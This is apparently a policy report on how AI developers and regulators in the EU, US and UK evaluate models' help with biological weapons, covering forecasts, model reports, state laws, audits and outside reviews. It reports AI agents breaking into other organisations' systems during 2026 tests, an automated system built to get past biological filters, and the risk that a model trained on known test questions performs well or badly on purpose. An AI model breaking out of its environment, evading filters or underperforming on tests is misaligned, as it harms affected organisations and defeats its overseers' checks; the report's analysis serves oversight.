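The forecasts may not be accurate. Outside experts predicted that AI would match a top team of virologists years later than it did. Developers know more about their own plans, but they also have a reason to predict late dates, because an early date invites scrutiny. The AI Office could discourage this by keeping every forecast and comparing it with what happened. One missed date would prove little, but bad luck would be a poor explanation if a company had given each of five models a 10% chance of passing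 a tier by a certain date and all five had passed by then.

A company can also make its forecasts impossible to check by rewording the tier they refer to. The Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a company has changed its framework, so a change like Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 in May 2026 would need a written reason. But the Code does not require the company to also report its next result under the old wording.

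### The report to the AI Office

Developers present the evidence in a Safety and Security Model Report. It must explain why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also include the relevant test results, how the developer got them and, where applicable, how they compare with human performance. The report also includes reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

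Two requirements should make the report much more informative than a typical system card. Companies must compare the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk with safeguards in place, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce it. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test looks like but are too few to check its quality. If a company had scored 10% of the answers wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples contained an error.

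The table shows when the AI Office receives this information and hears about serious incidents.

| What the company provides | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Its safety framework | Final at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days of that |
| The model report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company first sends a shorter version |
| Updates for its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
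| A first report on a death the model led to | 10 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| A first report on serious harm to health | 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |

A company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Office may receive the detailed test results three weeks after release if it considers the company to be acting in good faith. This delay may be tolerable for a closed model, which the company can restrict or withdraw, but it is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, because regulators could not recall the copies. The Code would be better if the delay did not apply to open-weight releases.

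Companies also have to update the report when something undermines their reasons for calling the risk acceptable. A developer that relied on filters and then found them switched off for contractors, as Anthropic did in 2026, would presumably have to update its report. Under the Code, the update is due within "a reasonable amount of time". Misuse that a company blocks before anyone is harmed may not count as a serious incident, but a near miss is also a reason to update the report.

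### What the Commission can do

The Commission had no power to enforce these duties in their first year. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to the model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order companies to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

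The Commission usually starts with a formal request for information. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### How the Commission has used its powers

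The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation with the requests. The safety questions covered security, the use of outside experts to test models, and monitoring after release. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

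The Commission doesn't intend to rely entirely on the companies' answers. In September it said it was building its own secure environments to test the most advanced models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

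The Commission received the replies on 24 November and has not imposed any penalties, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

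None of the steps made public so far is specifically about biological misuse. Virkkunen told dpa that the present risks are mainly in cyber security and that biological weapons are a more serious danger for the future. Answers to the August questions about outside testing could still include evidence about biology, but the Commission has not published them.

The cyber cases could nevertheless decide how far the Commission can go in biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act has exemptions for research before a product reaches the market, but Article 55 includes risks that arise during a model's development. If the Commission's reading prevails, it could also ask who has access to an unreleased model without biological filters. A broad exemption might force it to wait until the model goes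 on sale.

### Who decides how much uplift is too much

Suppose two developers run the same trial and both find that 10% of novices succeed with only the internet and 20% succeed with the model. The first has set its tier at a doubling of the success rate, so it has to add safeguards. The second has set its tier at half of all novices succeeding, so it releases the model as it is. Both tiers are measurable descriptions of what a model can do, and the Code contains no number that would show that the second developer set its tier too high.

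The company therefore decides first whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can later argue that a tier was not appropriate or that the company's reasons don't show the risk to be acceptable. The company could challenge a decision against it in the EU's courts, and judges might then have the final say on a question that biologists and statisticians have not settled.

This flexibility was deliberate. The third draft of the Code, from the European Commission (2025), contained no key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. There was good reason to omit them, because the size of an uplift depends heavily on the task. Claude Opus 4 more than doubled people's scores in Anthropic's written planning test, but Active Site's laboratory trial, which included the same model, found no significant uplift. Under a legal limit of twofold uplift, the model would have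 failed the first test and passed the second, so companies would soon learn to choose tests that their models could pass.

A fixed limit would also ignore safeguards. A model that triples novices' success in tests might add little risk if its filters work well, while an open-weight model with a smaller uplift could add more. Tests go out of date quickly, and the drafters suggested reviewing the Code only about every two years.

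But these are mostly arguments against putting one test and one ratio into the law. They don't show that each company should choose how much danger to the public is acceptable. A developer bears only part of the harm if it chooses wrongly. Competition also pushes it to accept too much risk, because a company that sets a cautious tier can lose customers to one that sets a lax tier and still complies.

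In Europe, developers send the full model report to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. This secrecy makes the problem worse because it leaves mostly officials to criticise a weak threshold, and they may see the evidence only after a release. American state laws rely more on publication, which at least lets outsiders criticise the threshold too.

Without a numerical limit, the law could also be hard to enforce. If the Commission fined the second developer, the company could say that nobody had told it a doubling was too much. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company had left out required evidence, such as outside testing or the comparison with safeguards switched off.

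The better compromise is to narrow the range of acceptable risk while keeping the choice of tests flexible. The Commission could publish worked examples, such as a trial result for an open-weight model that it would consider unacceptable without stronger safeguards, and revise them as evidence improves. It has already sent companies guidance on outside evaluation without rewriting the Code. Developers can currently set their own limits on acceptable risk, so published examples would still help even though some developers would aim to stay just below any published limit.

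## What American federal and state rules ask for

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Presidents have addressed dangerous models through executive orders, which a successor can revoke, and federal agencies have issued voluntary guidance. Most binding duties on developers now come from laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### The 2023 order and NIST's advice on measurement

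President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

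A lower limit made sense because a specialised model needs much less computing to become good at one narrow, possibly dangerous task. But both limits used training compute as a stand-in for danger, and neither was based on measured uplift. The order partly made up for this by requiring companies to report their red-teaming results, including whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the duty to report biological test results ended with it.

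In the same month, a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, gave developers detailed advice on measuring such dangers. It came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, the federal standards agency. The practices are voluntary, and NIST took comments on them until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

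The draft advises developers to start with cheap automated tests, which can indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and to move to costlier ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Its appendix on chemical and biological misuse treats uplift studies as generally more reliable than experts' opinions of a model's answers. It describes laboratory studies as the most comprehensive and most expensive kind.

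An uplift study should have enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to be concerning. Active Site's trial could rule out a tripling of novices' success, but not a doubling. The draft lets each developer decide how large an effect is concerning, so two companies could follow the same advice and need trials of very different sizes.

Other parts of the advice are easier to check. Developers should test participants' skills instead of asking about them, and let people attempt laboratory tasks several times, because they tend to improve a lot after early failures. If weeks of work have to fit into a few hours, the task should be made smaller too. Analysts should also look closely at the best performers. If 48 of 50 participants gain nothing from a model and two go from zero to a perfect score of 100, the average rises by only four points, even though those two are the ones who matter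 for security.

The draft also suggests measuring changes in participants' confidence and motivation. These measurements could give some indication of the number of attempts, an input to the expected-harm formula that trials usually ignore. They would be weak evidence, because a student feeling more motivated to finish a harmless exercise is little guide to whether a terrorist would attempt a real attack.

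The draft would let developers reuse the results of laboratory trials. If a trial has measured how much uplift an older model provides, a developer can argue that a new model with clearly lower scores on related questions presents a manageable risk. But new frontier models usually score higher than their predecessors, so this option mostly helps companies behind the frontier.

The choice of baseline is a weakness. The draft concerns marginal risk and tells developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have. Those tools include existing AI models, so the baseline rises with every release.

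The draft recommends that developers publish their sample-size and power calculations and err on the side of caution when tests conflict. It also advises care before publishing some of the results outsiders would most want to see, such as risk estimates for particular attack scenarios.

### A federal test for hacking but not for biology

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

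Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes this as the period before public release. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places it earlier, before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. It also states that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

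The order never mentions biological weapons, and only skill at cyber operations can make a model "covered". Officials with access to a covered model could also test it on virology, since the text doesn't forbid this. But a model that was dangerous in biology and mediocre at hacking would not be covered. This gap may be small for the leading language models, which tend to be strong in both fields. It is larger for specialised biological models, which the 2023 order was at least meant to cover.

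Extending the order to biology would require allowing for tests that take longer than its 30-day access period. Software can score many hacking tests automatically, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks. Officials could run benchmarks and short expert trials within the 30 days, but for a laboratory trial they would need to get the model earlier or continue testing after its release.

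#### Who sets the standard and who applies it

The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this weakens the framework's credibility, because no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. She proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

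There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government most. The case for secrecy is at least as strong in biology, where a realistic test question may itself contain dangerous information. But secrecy could also hide mistakes, such as the NSA choosing tests on which most models already scored near the maximum, or setting the threshold too high.

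Liu's proposal would fix part of this without requiring publication, since people with security clearances can check classified work. The assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already funds some of their work. An assessor that also reported to Congress would have less reason to please the department.

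The Congressional Research Service raises a more basic problem: the framework covers little if major developers decline to take part. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies may therefore feel less free to refuse than the order's wording suggests. Congressman Don Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the order for still leaving release decisions to the companies, according to JURIST.

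### Three state laws and one definition of catastrophe

California acted first, with SB 53. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly committee's analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

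California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. For biology, the model's contribution must be "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. Illinois uses the same words.

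Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with the companies' own. Anthropic's CB-2, for example, concerns weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. A large developer's published framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so the framework can't cover only pandemics.

"Expert-level assistance" is harder to interpret because it describes the quality of the help, not how much difference the help makes. A model that outscores virologists on a written test arguably gives expert-level assistance, even if a laboratory trial finds that novices do no better with it. The laws don't specify which kind of evidence should take precedence.

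They do exclude a model's output if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline is therefore the internet without foundation models. This is better than the baseline in NIST's draft, because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to an open-weight rival that gives the same answers.

The scope of the exclusion is still open to dispute. A standard textbook protocol is clearly exempt, but advice on why a particular person's experiment failed probably isn't, since nobody has published it. Much of what a good model offers, such as a plan that combines facts from 20 public papers, falls between these two cases.

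#### What developers must publish

All three laws concentrate on large developers. California and Illinois define a frontier model as one designed for general use and trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The frontier model definition excludes most specialised biological tools. The 2023 order set a lower compute threshold for those tools, but neither state law does.

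Under California's SB 53, a smaller company with a frontier model must publish little more than its contact details and the model's release date and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish anything about biological tests. The legislators acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that the state might then need another law.

Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. The table compares the three laws.

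| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from CBRN weapons | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, with expert-level help from a model | Closely similar | Same as California |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
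| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can check | State officials, who receive reports | An office in the state's financial regulator | State officials and an independent auditor |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

Large developers in California and Illinois must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The public doesn't see these summaries.

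The duty to explain changes may be one of the most useful requirements. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Europe's Code also requires a written reason for changes, but the document being changed goes mainly to the regulator. When Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, it called the change a clarification. The duty won't achieve much if a company can avoid it by describing a change that way.

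### Audits, incidents and penalties

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must report once a year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, rightly call this an audit of compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits as safety audits of frontier models, which is broader than what the act requires.

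Suppose a developer commits in its framework to adding safeguards once half of novices complete a biological task with its model's help. In a trial, 45% succeed, so it adds none. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the trial and followed its own rule, and the company would pass. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether half was a reasonable threshold.

An audit could still find serious problems. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including those that apply to contractors, so a good auditor might find a gap like the one in Anthropic's filters. The auditor and the developer are not allowed to have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

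Two California bills from 2025 proposed other kinds of checks. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state. In June 2026, the law firm Akerman still found no clear mechanism for verifying compliance in California or New York.

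Employees may be a better check than officials in those states. SB 53 protects staff who report dangers, and the Illinois law protects employees responsible for assessing the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger to public safety or a breach of the law. These employees may have run a trial themselves and know that the published summary leaves out its weaknesses.

Incident reports will provide little evidence about biological misuse. Under the California and Illinois laws, help with a weapon becomes a reportable incident only when catastrophic harm results. Anthropic's five blocked cases and the gap in its filters wouldn't qualify, because nobody was hurt. Near misses are much more common than catastrophes and could show regulators which safeguards are failing. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason.

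Penalties are small for companies of this size and far below the European maximum. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every half hour, and up to $3 million for each later one.

Both laws also give companies an incentive to write vague frameworks that may tell outsiders little, because a company must comply with its own framework. A company that promises a trial with 300 participants breaks the law if it runs one with 100, but it could legally run the smaller trial if it had promised only "appropriate testing".

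### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*.

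The accord could lead more companies to use outside auditors before the Illinois requirement begins in 2028. But if those auditors check a company only against its own controls, the accord has the same limitation as the Illinois law, without the law's fines.

Congress has many proposals to consider. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix of about 15 pages on legislative proposals for biosecurity and AI. One of the strictest federal bills on testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before they could release those systems. The government would then have its own test results, whereas the state laws rely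 on summaries from the companies.

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service also listed a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June, apparently the same one, that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Developers would benefit from having one set of rules, but the effect on the public would depend on what replaced the state laws, since a weak federal rule could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

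California and Illinois can each let developers comply with a designated federal standard instead of parts of the state law, provided the standard's incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Illinois also requires the standard to include independent audits. Executive Order 14409 contains neither incident-reporting rules nor an audit requirement, so it couldn't serve as the substitute in either state.

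Pressure for mandatory testing grew after Anthropic disclosed its five biological cases in September. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports increasing calls for government review to replace voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could be the focus of such a system.

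### How weak a study can be and still comply

SB 53 doesn't require evaluations to include a control group, a minimum number of participants or a confidence interval. A large developer could ask ten novices to plan a laboratory task with its model's help, with no control group, and conclude from their failure that the model poses no catastrophic risk. It would meet the law's publication requirements if its framework described this method and its report summarised the result.

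The best legal ground for challenging the company would be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If none of ten people succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, so an unqualified claim that the model is safe could be misleading. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and the company could point out that Anthropic and Reflection have published results from trials with similarly small groups.

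NIST's guidance could make that defence harder. Large developers must explain in their frameworks their approach to incorporating national standards and accepted industry best practices. If NIST issued a final version with firm advice on sample sizes, a company that ignored it would have more trouble calling a tiny trial reasonable. State law would then come closer to setting a standard of quality, although the guidance would remain voluntary.

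For now, American rules mostly require a developer to disclose its own method and findings. They seldom set a quality standard for the results. Europe's Code, by contrast, requires state-of-the-art evaluations and, with exceptions, outside testing.

Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. But companies that sell shares have to follow common accounting rules, so investors can compare their profits. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, which makes their results hard to compare. Investors who misjudge a company's accounts also lose their own money, whereas most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer.

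## Who checks the evidence

Developers design and run most of the biological tests of their own models, decide what the results mean and choose how much to publish. Europe's rules on outside evaluators and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 only partly change this. The results can mislead even if everyone involved is honest. A team about to release a model has to decide how many experts to consult, how long the model may work on a task and how to treat an ambiguous answer, and in each case the easier choice is the one that lets the release go ahead.

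Outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's October 2026 announcement about its biological filters on trust. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports that it built an automated system to attack the filters and compared it with its "bug bounties", which reward people for finding ways past them. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

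If the result holds up, the company can find weaknesses faster, which is good news. But Anthropic set the goal, built the system, ran the comparison and declared the goal met before publishing a detailed account. The result also makes outside checks harder, because a tester who relies on human ingenuity may now miss weaknesses that the company's tool would find.

Trials and expert panels are harder for outsiders to interpret than benchmarks, which usually come with sample questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the reports it examined. It found too little published information about the other tests to interpret their results. As models approach the maximum scores on benchmarks, developers have to rely more on these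 other tests, which they describe in less detail.

Some of this secrecy is necessary. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out company secrets, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. An attacker could use a description of the requests that get past a filter, and a rival could copy the filter's design. The case for withholding preliminary analyses is weaker, since staff often record their doubts in them. Readers of a redacted report also can't tell which of these reasons applies to a missing passage, or whether the company removed it out of embarrassment.

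### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangers including help with biological and chemical weapons. Developers give it access voluntarily. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't lose a customer when it reports unfavorable results. As a government body, it can also draw on intelligence about attackers that companies don't have.

Nobody has to act on what the institute finds. It also needs developers to keep cooperating, so it has some reason to word its criticism gently. When it publishes only a summary of a biological test, outsiders can't check its methods any better than they can check a company's.

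The American counterpart, at NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It agreed to do joint research with Scale AI in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the starting point. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark the two have produced together.

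DualChem has 600 questions with ambiguous uses, on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. With 600 questions, that score has a margin of sampling error of about four percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish a strong model from an average one but can't reliably rank two models that score 65% and 67%.

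Even when a model recognised that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. This is often right, since most people who ask an ambiguous question have a legitimate purpose. More worryingly, the team found that models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected them to refuse more often in those cases.

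Sehwag also described DualChem as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the published scores are for models working alone, and novices often fail to make full use of the information a model can provide. A high score would therefore be a reason to run an uplift trial, but it couldn't replace one.

Scale and the government keep the questions private because models can learn the answers to widely available tests. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check the questions for errors. The questions are also hard to keep private, because anyone testing a closed model normally has to send them to the developer's computers. The tester therefore needs an agreement that the developer won't store the questions or train on them.

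Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. No general federal rule requires a developer to change a model because of its DualChem score. The federal assessment under the June 2026 executive order is classified and covers only cyber abilities, so it doesn't fill this gap.

#### A laboratory for defence

Britain is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is easily confused with the AI Security Institute. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab's mission is to use frontier AI to strengthen biosecurity, starting with earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Its stated mission doesn't include judging whether a company's model is safe to release.

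The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee.

This funding makes sense for a laboratory that wants to use the companies' models to design vaccines. If ministers later asked the lab to test those models, it would have a serious conflict of interest, because two companies with a stake in the results would be providing up to two thirds of its resources. The lab could still help with evaluation indirectly, because its scientists will learn which parts of real biological research the models speed up, and that would help others design better tests.

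### SecureBio and the unredacted evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, has two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Andrew Liu of SecureBio reviewed the company's unredacted chemical and biological evidence. SecureBio described the review as the first of its kind, in a description included in Homeland Security News Wire's reading list *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

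Only a reviewer with access to the unredacted text can check whether the missing passages support the company's conclusion. Redaction can make a model look safer than it is, for example by removing the task at which the model did best. It can also make a sound argument look weak, because the missing passages may contain the most convincing evidence of safety, such as a detailed list of the model's mistakes in a dangerous task.

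SecureBio is well qualified for this work but has many ties to the companies it might have to criticise. Two of its leaders, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), explain in *SecureBio AI* that it licenses tests to several frontier developers and has assessed models for them before release. It has also supplied training data and lists of dangerous topics that developers used in designing several frontier models. Its other income includes grants from the developers' industry body and a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

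SecureBio co-developed several of the automated tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than the one Liu reviewed. An unofficial summary of the model's system card, titled *SecureBio*, lists a long virology task and the Virology Capabilities Test among them. People who helped write a test can explain it best, but they are less likely to notice if it measures the wrong thing.

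None of this shows that SecureBio's review was biased. Few people understand both virology and language models, and many of them already work with the developers, so a rule against all ties to developers might leave only reviewers who couldn't judge the evidence. A narrower, more practical rule would require reviewers to publish their financial links to the developer and let someone else assess any test they helped write.

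Governments depend on the same small group. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has a biology research contract with the American centre and is part of a contract to provide biological evaluations to the EU's AI Office. These contracts make SecureBio less dependent on any single company, but they also mean that a flaw in its approach could affect a developer's own assessment, the government's check on it and an outside review. In that case, reassuring results from all three would be much weaker evidence than they seemed.

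### METR's review of another section

METR's review of a different section of the same Risk Report was much more critical. The section argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

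Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests in this area, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, they would all have answered "Unlikely", even though 30% is far too high to support a claim of very low risk.

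Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

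Even if nobody is pressured to change their answer, following up on only the worrying answers biases the result. Some of the other 11 people may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable. A biology panel would have the same problem if the company followed up only with the experts who were alarmed.

Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no", although this person never directly answered the question. METR listed the miscount as a significant problem in its original review, then removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. A reader of the public report could not have found the error, because METR learned of it from private correspondence.

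METR also objected to the survey's wording, which told staff that their answers would help rule a higher danger level in or out and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Its own trials with software developers led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%.

#### Why METR still agreed

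METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Much of this evidence appeared after Anthropic had released the model, so it couldn't have justified the release.

Several months without a public report would be little reassurance about biological misuse, because people developing a weapon would hide their work. The same absence of reports would be stronger evidence that no company had automated most of its software research, because a company that had would probably boast about it.

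The review's verdict doesn't apply to the report's chemical and biological sections, which it did not cover. But METR questioned one argument that matters for biology. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming it would happen no later than the automation of dangerous research elsewhere. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, perhaps using uplift trials in several fields. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The same is true of weapons work, and a model that halved the time a skilled team needed could be dangerous even if the team still had to direct it.

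#### What the invitation allowed

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, some results from its internal monitoring and a private supplement to the report. METR began its review on 6 March 2026 and delivered both versions of it on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. If a developer has only days between finishing a model and releasing it, a reviewer can't complete a review like this before the release without starting on an earlier version of the model.

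Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed the company to remove sensitive information from the review and to veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing and allowed the criticism to appear. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it had never come out. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

Companies probably shouldn't be able to veto the publication of outside reviews, because a veto can distort the public record even if they rarely use it. If a company blocks the three most critical of ten reviews, the other seven will make its evidence look better than it is. While they still have a veto, companies should announce every outside review when it starts.

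### The outside check on Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, a group of outside researchers assessed Anthropic's public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, its threshold for helping well-funded teams develop new weapons. The researchers agreed that it probably didn't, but thought the evaluation would be too shallow for more powerful models.

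Their main concern was how much the conclusion depended on the judgement of a few people. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Small panels can easily miss a danger that only some specialists would recognise. If one specialist in five would notice that a model had solved a hard problem, a panel of three has a 51% chance of including nobody who would. For a panel of ten, the chance is 11%.

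More experts would help, but consulting them takes time that developers often lack before a release. The researchers therefore also wanted new automated tests of the steps that hold attackers back. As far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May. Automated tests are quick to repeat on each new model, but they can also become saturated quickly.

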